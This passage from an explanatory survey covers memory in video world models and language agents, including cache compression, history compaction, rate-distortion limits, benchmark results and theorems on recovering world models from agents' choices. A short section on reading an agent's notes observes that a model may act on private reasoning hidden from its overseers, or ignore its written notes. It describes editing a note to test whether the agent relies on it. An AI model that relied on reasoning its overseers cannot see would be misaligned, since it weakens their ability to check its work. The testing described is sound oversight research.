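LingBot-World-Fast gains nothing from more than 1.5 frames. Matrix-Game-2.0 keeps improving slowly up to the full three frames, so compression saves memory but slightly lowers its quality.

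Compression also makes room for more chunks. In another experiment, Yi and colleagues fixed the space for retrieved material at the size of three uncompressed chunks and filled it with three whole chunks, six at half size or nine at a third. Six chunks gave the best (lowest) score on both models. With three, six and nine chunks, LingBot-World-Fast scored 0.468, 0.455 and 0.482, and Matrix-Game-2.0 scored 0.496, 0.462 and 0.499. With nine, only the first frame of each chunk fits, so the views that the camera revealed between those frames are lost. When the space could grow, retrieving more chunks generally improved the results.

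WorldKV reduces memory access more than storage. Its cache is half the size but still grows with every new frame. The stored chunks can be kept in main memory instead of the graphics processor's own memory, but Yi and colleagues report that moving them back when needed is currently too slow for real-time use.

### Four designs with the same amount of memory

A model may redraw a room correctly without remembering it, either because it saw a similar room in training or because it guesses from the frames just before. Tirmazi built a test that separates these possibilities. Its world is a grid of 8 × 8 rooms, each made of 16 × 16 tiles such as rock or water. The program generates new rooms for every session, so the model can't have learned them in training. An observer walks at random from room to room, and whenever it returns to a room, the model has to predict the tiles.

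The model makes each prediction twice, once from the true history and once from a history in which everything before the last five steps is replaced with steps from another world. The retrieval gain is the difference in accuracy between the two runs. A model that guesses from nearby rooms does equally well in both, so its gain is zero.

Tirmazi trained four eight-layer designs with about 14 million parameters each. All four use attention, so the experiment compares ways to shrink a cache and does not test recurrent states.

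- The decoder-only design is the ordinary transformer. Each layer stores its own key and value for every token, which makes 16 vectors per token.
- In the causal encoder-decoder, which DeepSeek introduced, the four upper layers compute their keys and values from the output of the fourth layer. The model can read a long history faster because the upper layers need not process all of it, but it still stores 16 vectors per token.
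- A variant of this design also limits the four lower layers to a sliding window of two steps. Only the upper layers then have a growing cache, with 8 vectors per token.
- The decoder-decoder goes one step further and lets the four upper layers share a single key and value, so it stores just 2 vectors per token.

One step in the test world takes nine tokens, eight for the types of tile and one for the observer's movement. Tirmazi gave each design room for 2,304 vectors, about 3.5 MB. In the decoder-decoder, this is enough for 2,304 ÷ (2 × 9) = 128 steps. The variant with sliding windows has room for 32 steps, and the other two designs have room for 16. Tirmazi leaves out the little extra space that the small windows of the lower layers take, because it does not grow. He trained the designs with shorter histories from scratch, so that an unfamiliar length would not put them at a disadvantage.

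With this budget, the decoder-decoder could retrieve rooms after gaps of up to 127 steps, while the other designs got much worse once the gap exceeded their history. But when Tirmazi gave every design a 128-step history, whatever memory that took, the decoder-decoder's advantage disappeared. For gaps of 64 to 127 steps, its gain was 0.39, against 0.54 for the ordinary transformer, which needed 28.3 MB. The decoder-decoder's smaller cache holds a longer history in the same space, but the model retrieves each room less accurately.

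In these tests the models read true images of the rooms. In normal use, a video model reads its own earlier images, which Tirmazi calls dreaming. To test this, he gave the models a true image on the first visit to each room and stored their own predictions on later visits. On loops of 128 steps, the two designs without sliding windows kept a gain of 0.28 to 0.42. The gain of the two designs with sliding windows, including the decoder-decoder, fell to 0.09 or less, and it was at most 0.14 even on loops of eight steps. Tirmazi does not know why the windows have this effect. At least in this small world, the long memory of the decoder-decoder is of little use to a model that must rely on its own images.

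### Compacting the record outside the model

Tirmazi also tried to extend the models' memory without changing the models. Programs that run language agents often shorten a long history before passing it to the model, usually by replacing it with a written summary. His program does something similar for rooms. It records the whole session and keeps only the latest image of each room, so a walk through rooms A, B, A, B, C, B, C, D, C, D becomes A, B, C, D.

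The models had only read histories in which each room adjoins the last, so the program sends them a short walk that passes through every visited room and ends at the current one, rather than a plain list of rooms. Planning the walk is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is hard to solve exactly, so the program uses a well-known approximation.

The gain for rooms last seen 128 to 511 steps earlier was between 0.03 and 0.06 with the ordinary history, because those rooms were no longer in the model's input. When the program compacted the history each time it filled up, the gain rose to between 0.44 and 0.54. A shortened history of the same length with only the latest steps gave almost no gain, so the improvement comes from which rooms the program keeps.

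This also makes the history faster to access. Once an ordinary history is full, each new step pushes out the oldest one and shifts the position of all the others, so the stored keys and values no longer match. The model then has to read all 128 steps again, which took the ordinary transformer 14.5 milliseconds, compared with 5.7 milliseconds for a step that could use the cache. If a program compacts the history only when it is full, the model has to reread it on 8 of 512 steps.

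The compacted record grows with the number of rooms visited instead of the length of the session, like a robot's graph of places with a picture attached to each. It also has the weaknesses of a map. Because the program keeps only the latest image of a room, a mistake the model makes on a return visit replaces the original. The program can always identify the observer's room because it counts moves on a regular grid. With a camera that moves freely, it would first have to determine which images show the same place, which is the loop-closure problem again.

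## Language agents that shorten their own history

A language agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The program sends the model a text describing the task and what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, such as opening a web page, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model keeps no memory between calls (a KV cache only avoids processing the same text twice), so the text has to contain everything about the task that the model needs. But every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can process at once. An agent that works for days will fill it and must then shorten its history.

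### Four ways to shorten a history

Suppose an agent organising a conference has compared six halls, booked one, and is now writing to caterers. One email from the hall mentioned that the loading door closes at four o'clock.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a summary when the window is nearly full, and to continue from the summary alone. The agent loses whatever the summary omits, such as the loading door in "hall booked for 14 May, caterers next". It may discover the omission when a caterer asks about deliveries, or it may guess a time because nothing in the summary marks the gap. Looking something up takes little computation because the summary is already in the text, but writing each summary takes an extra call to the model.

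*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) surveys this and more elaborate methods. A system called Context-Folding lets the agent open a separate branch for a subtask, such as finding a hall. When the agent finishes the subtask, it removes the steps in between from its history and keeps only the outcome. It loses its record of the other five halls and why it rejected them. This matters only if the booked hall cancels, because the agent then has to repeat the search.

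MEM1 keeps a single note of constant size. At every turn, the model rewrites the note to include the latest observation and remove what seems redundant. This works much like a recurrent network, and the counting limit on fixed-size memory applies to it too. The agent loses a little information at every turn, so if it drops a price at turn 5, it can't recover the price from the note when someone asks for it at turn 50. In return, every call to the model stays short.

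MemGPT treats the context window like a computer's main memory and an outside store like its disk. The model issues commands to move text into the store and search for it later. If the store holds the original emails, the agent loses nothing permanently, but it must start a search and find the right email. When a search finds nothing, the agent can immediately try other words. Each lookup takes at least one extra step, and the results take up room in the window. If the agent stores summaries instead of the original emails, it loses the same details that an ordinary summary would.

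According to Colaco and Lahjouji, developers of systems that summarise, fold or rewrite an agent's history report that the text in the context window shrinks to between a third and a tenth of its length with no loss of accuracy. These results are averages, which can hide failures on rare questions.

### Rate-distortion theory

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory describes how far we can compress a record if we accept some errors. The rate is the number of bits we keep, and the distortion is the average error, by a measure that we choose in advance. For a record X, a reconstruction X̂ and an error measure d, the lowest possible rate is

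R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all reconstructions with E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D

where I is mutual information, as in Clio's objective.

For example, suppose an agent has to remember 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, with both answers equally likely, and the distortion is the share of facts it gets wrong. A perfect memory takes 1,000 bits. With only 500 bits, the agent could store half the facts and guess the others, and would get 25% wrong. A better code exists. In this case the formula gives a rate per fact of

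R(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

which is 0.5 bits when D is 0.11. So 500 bits are enough to get all but about 11% of the facts right, if the code spreads its errors over all of them instead of dropping half.

Colaco and Lahjouji treat an agent's memory as a rate-distortion problem. The agent compresses its history into a memory of at most B bits, then receives a question and answers it from the memory. The distortion is the average loss over the questions the agent expects.

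A memory can do well by this measure and still fail completely on some questions. Suppose the agent knows 100 facts and has room for ten. Ten facts answer 95% of questions, and the other 90 split the remaining 5% evenly. The best summary keeps the ten common facts, so the agent answers 95% of questions correctly and fails or has to guess on the rest. Over 20 unrelated questions, the probability of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Training will not help much, since each dropped fact comes up in only one of 1,800 questions. Colaco and Lahjouji make the same criticism of systems that learn what to drop from rewards, because the rewards reflect the average loss.

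They also derive a minimum error rate for a memory that is too small:

P(error) ≥ (H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log₂ |𝒴|

Here H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer once we know the question, in bits, and |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. If the answer is one of 1,024 equally likely booking codes and the memory keeps four bits about it, the formula gives an error rate of at least (10 − 4 − 1) / 10 = 50%. The true rate is about 98%, because four bits only narrow the code down to one of 64 and the agent has to guess among them.

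Like Mamba with the phone books, the agent has to compress its history before it knows the question. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that this adds roughly H(Q) bits to the memory it needs, where H(Q) is the uncertainty about which question will come. I think this is far too low in general. If an agent has 100 booking codes of ten bits each and knows which one someone will ask for, it needs to store only ten bits. If it doesn't know, it needs all 1,000 bits to be sure of answering, although H(Q) is only 6.6 bits.

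An agent that keeps the originals avoids this problem. Colaco and Lahjouji tested this with a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters, which read a long document in pieces and had to remember twelve facts. When the agent periodically overwrote its memory with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts. When it kept every piece in an archive and searched for the right one, it recalled about 95%. Both agents gave the model the same amount of text, but the archive takes far more storage than the summary. A larger model would probably also write better summaries. Colaco and Lahjouji had predicted that errors would grow faster than the number of summaries. The results only weakly support that prediction, because the agent lost about half the facts however often it summarised.

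A more capable model cannot fully make up for being given a bad summary. In *What Does Information Theory Say About Designing Agentic Systems?*, He, Narayan and colleagues had one model condense long documents and another answer questions from the result. Accuracy rose by 60% when the condensing model grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, but by only 12% when the answering model grew from 70 to 405 billion.

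### Storing only what a world model cannot predict

An agent that visits a website every day sees nearly the same pages each time. If it has a world model that predicts most of a page, it does not need to store the whole page again. *MemoWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a memory for language agents on this idea.

An encoder first turns each observation, such as a web page, into a list of codes. The world model then uses the earlier observations and the agent's actions to assign a probability to every possible value of each code. A value with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. Suppose one code showed whether a form was saved after the agent clicked "Save", and the model assigned a 97% probability to the form being saved. Storing that the form was saved would then take 0.04 bits, and storing that it was not would take 5.1 bits.

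MemoWM also leaves some codes out entirely, and the world model fills in their most probable values when the agent reads the memory. The system stores a code only if

e × V ≥ λ × H

where e is the estimated probability that the model's prediction is wrong, V is how much an error in this code typically harms the agent's answers, and H is the number of bits the code is expected to take. Zeng and colleagues estimate V in advance by changing one code at a time and measuring how the answers change. The constant λ sets the exchange rate between storage and errors.

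With λ = 0.05, for example, a code with e = 0.3, V = 0.5 and H = 2 is worth storing, because eV = 0.15 is more than λH = 0.10. A code with e = 0.8, V = 0.1 and H = 6, which might represent an advertisement that changes on every visit, is harder to predict but not worth storing, because eV = 0.08 is less than λH = 0.30. So storing the least predictable codes is not enough. Zeng and colleagues compared several rules at settings that reduced answer quality equally. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty needed 42% more storage than MemoWM, which was worse than choosing codes at random (33% more).

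The rule doesn't use the true value of a code, so the program that reads the memory can repeat every decision and work out which codes were stored. MemoWM therefore doesn't have to store a list of them. But the rule also can't make an exception for an event that the model was confident would not happen. If a shop's website rejects a card after accepting it 500 times, and MemoWM leaves out the code for the rejection, the memory will show that the shop accepted the card. Zeng and colleagues warn that reconstruction can introduce incorrect details or omit important evidence.

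MemoWM was tested on five collections of questions about long histories. One of them, AMA-Bench, tests whether agents can recall events from web tasks, explain their causes and keep track of changes. MemoWM answered 43.6% of its questions correctly and stored 2.3 kilobits per observation. A standard archive with search answered 44.9% and stored 5.6 kilobits. MEM1, which keeps a single note, answered 15.0%. MemoWM used 59% less storage than the archive and scored about one percentage point lower, a difference little larger than the variation between runs.

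Part of the saving comes from the encoder. Without the step that turns its output into discrete codes, the memory took 263 kilobits per observation. Adding that step alone reduced this to 7.1, still more than the archive. Using the world model's probabilities halved it to 3.5, and leaving out codes brought it down to 2.3, while accuracy hardly changed.

This compression saves storage but makes the memory slower to read. Each prediction depends on the reconstructed observations before it, so to read the fortieth observation, a program first has to reconstruct the previous thirty-nine. It can avoid this by keeping a search index, but Zeng and colleagues leave such indexes out of their main storage figures because a program can regenerate them. Errors could also build up from one reconstruction to the next, though the researchers found little sign of this over 40 steps.

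### How large the world model should be

A larger world model predicts better, so each experience takes fewer bits. On AMA-Bench, Zeng and colleagues stored every code and enlarged the model, which reduced the cost from about 4,510 to 4,070 bits per transition (one step from an observation to the next). But the agent also has to store the model. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with P parameters adds 16P/N bits to each of N transitions:

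total storage per transition = 16P/N + R(P)

where R(P) is the average number of bits that a transition takes with a model of that size. As P grows, R(P) falls more and more slowly while the first term keeps rising, so the total has a minimum. In their main comparison, it lay at about 5 to 7 million parameters.

The best model size depends on how much the agent will remember. It was about 0.54 million parameters for 10,000 transitions and rose towards 29 million for very long histories. A model with 29 million parameters takes up 464 million bits, so if it saved 440 bits per transition, the agent would need to store about a million transitions before the savings offset the model's own size.

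### Keeping uncertainty in the notes

An agent can also lose information by writing down a conclusion too early. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calls an online service several times, gets no reply, and writes "API X failed" in its notes (an API is the interface through which programs use a service). The service may only have been limiting calls for a few minutes. But if the agent believes the note, it will not call again, so it will not learn whether the service is working.

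Their system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions, each with a score between 0 and 1. When a new observation supports a conclusion, the system updates its score p to

p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

where Δ is the strength of the new evidence, as judged by a language model. A score of 0.7 and new evidence of 0.5 give 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The agent sees all the candidates with their scores, so it can decide to try the service again.

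This is a rough substitute for a belief state. The scores of competing conclusions need not add up to one, and Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities. The formula also treats each observation as independent evidence, so three failed calls in the same minute count three times. If an observation supports a rival conclusion, the old conclusion remains visible, but its score drops to 0.25 however much evidence it had. A single misleading observation can therefore reverse the ranking.

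Even so, agents with BeliefMem completed 59.9% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, compared with 54.0% for the best rival memory and 22.4% without any memory. When Liao and colleagues hid the scores and alternatives from the agent, it completed 51.8%. They also planted false conclusions in the memory, and BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of them as a version that stored only one conclusion.

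### The form of the description

Two texts can contain the same facts but not be equally useful to a model. *State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fairly small open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The current position is all an agent needs to choose the next move, so it can safely forget how it got there.

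Most models did better with a summary of at most 25 tokens than with the full history. DeepSeek-R1-14B, for example, rose from 0.46 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 means it solved the puzzle. In a separate test, it scored 0.35 with the full history, 0.49 with its own summaries and 0.57 with a program's perfect descriptions of the position. The short descriptions helped, but errors in the model's own summaries reduced the benefit. The smallest model scored zero even with the perfect description, which suggests it couldn't use one.

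Summaries were less reliable on tasks with more to keep track of. Some left out how far away an object was. Others included a pickup that had not happened, and the agent then stopped as if the task were complete. Summarizing also did not reduce total computation. The model chose each action from a shorter text, but the system also called it at every step to write the next summary from the full history.

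The format of the position also affected scores. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 when the position was described in ordinary sentences, 0.27 when it was a structured list and 0.22 when it was a grid of numbers. All three formats had the same content, but some models mistook the −1 that marked an empty place in the grid for a disk. Ordinary sentences were the safest choice across models, though a few models did slightly better with structured lists. On tasks that required spatial reasoning, asking the model to draw its own map in text characters helped more than giving it pictures. Wong and colleagues say this is because drawing makes the model work out the layout.

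### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

Results from September 2026 suggest that memory handling matters for the strongest models too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the program that connects the model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management.

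The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is also large when the setting is the same. At the highest setting the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and at the third-highest they were 54.8% and 99.9%. However, the harnesses differ in more than how they shorten the history. With the standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness compacts long conversations and also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize didn't test these features separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

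OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that also changed two things at once, whether the model kept its private reasoning and how its history was shortened. The official harness at the time discarded the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game again at each move from a record of its actions and some brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

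Better memory also made Astra more efficient. In the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast with OpenAI's context management. It still scored 96.7% with the reasoning setting at "none".

### Reading an agent's notes

An engineer can read an agent's notes without a probe, although it may take some practice. Astra invented a shorthand for the games. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Another note listed the coordinates of the controls that lengthen or turn parts of a machine. MemoWM's codes are much harder to interpret, and some of the values recovered from them are the world model's guesses. However, the program can distinguish the values it filled in, so a designer could have it mark them.

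A model may rely on information that is not in its readable notes. Astra did best with a harness that also passes on private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so someone who reads only the notes could miss the plan behind a move. A model may also ignore its notes, much as some of the models that La Malfa and colleagues tested wrote down maps but did not use them.

An engineer can test whether an agent relies on its notes by editing one, for example by changing "left" to "right" in a note about which drawer holds a key. If the agent still opens the left drawer, it either ignored the note or got the information from somewhere else, such as an earlier message or its private reasoning. An engineer who can't read that reasoning has to examine the network's activity instead, which requires access to the model itself.

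## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

An engineer who cannot look inside an agent can still give it goals and observe its choices. Those choices can reveal a whole map that nobody put into the agent, as the post robot's table of shortest routes showed. Researchers have long tried to prove that every capable agent must similarly contain a model of its environment.

### The good regulator theorem

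The best-known attempt is Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Conant and Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A regulator responds to changes in a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The paper's theorem measures steadiness by entropy, the uncertainty about the outcome in bits.

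*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the good regulator theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that a regulator that minimizes entropy must have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Calling this policy a "model" is a matter of interpretation. The policy assigns an action to each state of the system, and the actions are then treated as a representation of the states.

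However, the policy may assign the same action to every state. Suppose a program controls the blinds of a darkroom, and the sun shines half the time. If the blinds are always open, the room is bright half the time and its brightness has one bit of entropy, whereas if they are always closed, the room is always dark and the entropy is zero. No regulator can do better, so by this reading a program that always keeps the blinds closed is a model of the weather. But nobody could learn anything about the weather from it, because it does the same thing in all conditions. Richens and colleagues make this objection and cite a 2021 discussion of it by John Wentworth.

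### Agents that can achieve many goals

Richens and colleagues replace the single steady outcome with a large set of goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. They also assume that the transition probabilities stay the same over time, the agent always sees the true state, and its policy is deterministic. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition function.

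In the simplest goals, the agent must reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in it. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine through a fixed series of steps or finds an engineer and reports the fault.

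The agent may fall short of the best possible policy by an amount limited by its failure rate δ. Researchers call this shortfall regret. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.04 must achieve it with probability at least 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768. The same δ must hold for every goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

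They prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Planning uses a model and a goal to produce a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a model and a policy to infer the goal. Richens and colleagues add the missing third case, in which an outsider infers the model from the goal and the policy.

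### Reading a probability from a series of bets

Suppose the post robot sometimes has to push a sticky door, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. An outsider who does not know this number gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. The robot can turn left and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or turn right and then have it open more than k times in ten pushes. The first turn only shows which alternative the robot has chosen.

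The robot can always find its way back to the door, so its chance of success depends only on how often the door opens. The table gives this chance for the four most informative values of k.

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

As the outsider raises k from 0 to 10, a competent robot bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and switches to "at most k" at k = 7. The proof divides this switching value by the number of tries, which gives 7/10 = 0.7. The published algorithm first subtracts 0.5 from the switching value, which gives 0.65. The 0.7 estimate matches the true probability exactly partly by luck, since a robot would switch at the same place for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

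An imperfect robot may choose the worse bet, but only if that bet is nearly as good as the better one. At k = 7, the worse bet succeeds 0.38/0.62 = 62% as often as the better one, so a robot can make this mistake only if δ is at least 0.38. With δ = 0.04, it has to switch exactly where a perfect robot would. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the outsider would estimate 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

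The outsider needs only the robot's first move for each value of k, so the robot doesn't have to push the door during the questioning. The outsider can find where that move switches with four questions, by starting in the middle of the range and halving it each time. Repeating this for every state, action and possible result recovers the whole transition function.

### What the bound guarantees

Each push adds two sub-goals, one to reach the door and push it and another to get the required result. The first turn adds one more, so a goal with ten pushes has depth 21. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.04, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.148 at this depth, just under 0.095 at depth 50 and 0.047 at depth 201. To halve this bound, the outsider has to make the goals about four times as deep.

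The guarantee also covers agents that fail most of the time. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, yet at depth 201 its choices still reveal the probability to within 0.145. At depth 1,921 the error bound is again 0.047. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can achieve very long goals, even with a high failure rate, must have learned a very accurate model.

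If they are right, designers cannot avoid learning a model by building agents without one, as Brooks recommended. Any agent that achieves enough long goals will have learned the transition probabilities, so training it is at least as hard as learning them. Grimm and colleagues proved a similar result, that a rich enough set of tasks rules out every model except the true one. But their theorem concerned a model that the agent plans with, and here the agent need not have been designed to contain one.

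A companion theorem covers agents whose goals each have to be met at the next step. Suppose such an agent must get into the corridor in one move and can push either of two doors. If it pushes the left one, an outsider learns only that the left door is at least as likely to open as the right, not how likely either is to open. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability, because its choices would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effect. Such an agent might still have a world model, but it doesn't need one to act optimally.

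### A test with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in each state. They used a simpler method in which the agent chooses between two streaks. For the sticky door, three openings in a row have a probability of 0.34, a single failure has 0.30, and four openings in a row have 0.24. A competent robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. Together, these choices imply that the door's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72.

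The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps in the environment, with ten agents for each amount. For agents with 10,000 steps, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 from depth 200 onwards. For agents with 500 steps, the error fell from 0.171 to 0.155 and then levelled off.

Longer goals cannot reveal more than the agent has learned, which would explain why the error levels off. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average. With 100 tries, an estimate of a probability of 0.2 is typically off by about 0.03.

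All the agents violated the theorem's main assumption, because they failed completely on some goals of every length, however much experience they had. That makes δ = 1, so the bound divides by zero and guarantees nothing. Recovery still worked. The average error was smaller for agents that could handle longer goals with an average failure rate of 0.04, and it shrank with goal length at about the rate that the theorem gives for the worst case. So the method seems to need only good average performance, even though the proof relies on the worst-case assumption.

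The test was also easy because each agent had an explicit model, learned from its random steps, and planned with it perfectly. The recovery method had no access to that model, but the researchers had designed the agents to have one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on a network trained without an explicit model, such as the blind navigation agents.

### Agents that choose at random

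Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows for both. For a random policy, the outsider looks at which bet the agent is more likely to take instead of which one it takes. The failure rate must now be below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet still succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, yet the outsider can learn nothing from its choices.

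Randomness in the agent's choices weakens the guarantee. For P = 0.7, δ = 0.04 and goals with 100 tries, the error is at most about 0.07, compared with 0.047 for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes compares this to testing whether a number is prime, where a fast randomised test needs only well-known facts about arithmetic, but the fast deterministic test relies on deeper mathematics.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. "At most k openings in ten pushes" is a long list of alternatives, one for each qualifying order of successes and failures, and the two bets together cover all 1,024 orders. An agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities even if it is competent only at choosing between two sequences, like the streaks in the experiment. The error then shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

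Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over all the bets. He starts from a formula for a single bet between an event and its opposite. If the better side wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent puts probability w on the worse side, its regret is

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For the sticky door at k = 6, the better bet wins with probability 0.65, so m is 0.15. An agent that takes the worse bet one time in ten has a regret of 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.046. If m were 0.01, an agent that always took the worse bet would have a regret of 0.04. Low regret therefore shows that an agent picks the better bet when it is clearly better, but gives little evidence about the agent's choices when both bets are close to a coin toss.

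To estimate a probability, Nayebi adds up the agent's probability of betting on "more than k" for each k, subtracts 0.5, and divides by the number of tries. For a perfect robot at the sticky door, this gives (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. A robot that picks the better bet 90% of the time gives (7 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 − 0.5)/10 = 0.62, so random mistakes shift the estimate only slightly.

### Agents that cannot see the true state

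The result for partial observability in Cifuentes's paper holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never learns where it is. This is because the goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can recognise them. A post robot with no sensors could wander at random until it had pushed the sticky door ten times, without knowing that it had done so. The only decision that matters is its first turn, and to choose correctly it has to know how often the door opens.

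Cifuentes notes that this depends on how the goals are worded. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying environment. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

Nayebi's approach is closer to what we usually want from an agent with limited senses. His tests are about future observations, for example whether the robot will see the lift if it goes through the next door on the right. The agent bets for or against, and someone then carries out the action to see whether it was right.

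A robot stands in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, which look identical. It will see the lift with probability 0.9 on the fourth floor and 0.1 on the seventh. If its memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way on whether it will see the lift. This is the better bet on one floor, but on the other it wins only a ninth as often as the better bet would, a regret of 0.89. The robot's average regret over the two floors is 0.44. If such pairs make up a tenth of its tests, they alone add 0.044 to its average regret, so a robot with a lower average must remember something that tells the floors apart.

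Nayebi proves in general that an agent with low regret cannot merge two histories that call for confident bets in opposite directions. Earlier results had shown that keeping a belief state is enough for an agent to act optimally. Nayebi's theorem shows that an agent that does well on enough such bets must keep at least part of the information in a belief state.

A bet for or against an event does not reveal the event's probability given the agent's history. The robot will bet on seeing the lift whether that probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To estimate it, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the event to a lottery with a chance of 0.65 but not to one with a chance of 0.75, the probability is probably about 0.7. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. The guarantee weakens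 quickly as regret increases, and with an average regret of 0.04 the typical error could be as large as 0.29.

Nayebi proves that even with a perfect reading of the transition function, we can predict what an action would do but, in general, not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose two electric doors each open half the time, and the robot pushes the left one, which stays shut. If the doors fail independently, the right one would have opened with probability ½. If they share an unreliable power supply, it would have stayed shut too. The transition function is the same in both cases because each door still opens half the time.

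### When the agent is not competent everywhere

All these results assume that an agent is good at the goals in question. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is good at all of them. They prove that if a deterministic agent chooses actions based on the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, its failure rate exceeds any fixed limit below 1 once the goals are deep enough. For example, if an agent uses a route that is 1% less reliable than the best one, and the goal requires 300 successful trips, it succeeds only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% as often as the best policy. An outsider therefore can't rely on ever deeper goals to make up for an agent's mistakes.

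An incompetent agent's choices can also mislead an observer about its world model. Suppose the robot switches bets at k = 4 although the door opens 70% of the time. An observer who assumes that the robot is competent will infer that it puts the probability at 0.4. The robot may really believe this, or it may know the correct figure and be bad at working out bets. Lu and colleagues prove that whenever an agent falls short on a set of goals, one can construct a wrong world model in which the same policy would do well on them. Without outside information, an observer may therefore be unable to tell whether the agent has a bad model or plans badly.

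Richens and colleagues also describe a different assumption, that the agent chooses well by the standards of its own model. The same algorithm then returns that model, with the same error bound, so an outsider can recover what the agent believes instead of what is true. This can help someone find an agent's mistaken beliefs, but it assumes from the start that the agent has a model and plans with it fairly consistently.

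Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent one transition at a time by asking it to choose between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n tries. With ten tries at the sticky door, a competent robot prefers seven openings to either six or eight. These preferences place the probability that the door opens on a given try between 7/11 and 8/11, or 0.64 and 0.73. The method certifies a transition if its true probability lies within the limits implied by the agent's choices. The error bound for certified transitions is much tighter than that of Richens and colleagues. In one comparison at a depth of 100, the bounds were 0.67 and 5.3 percentage points, respectively.

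The outsider must already know the true probability, or have a good estimate of it from a simulator or records. The method can therefore show which parts of the environment the agent knows, but the outsider can't use it to learn anything new about those parts.

Lu and colleagues used the method to find certified transitions in a maze of 625 cells, then placed a key and a door at those transitions. The agent planned nearly optimal routes to the key and then to the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops. As in the earlier experiment, the agent planned with an explicit model, so the researchers knew that the difference came from its knowledge of the maze.

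### Rare events and distinctions that no goal tests

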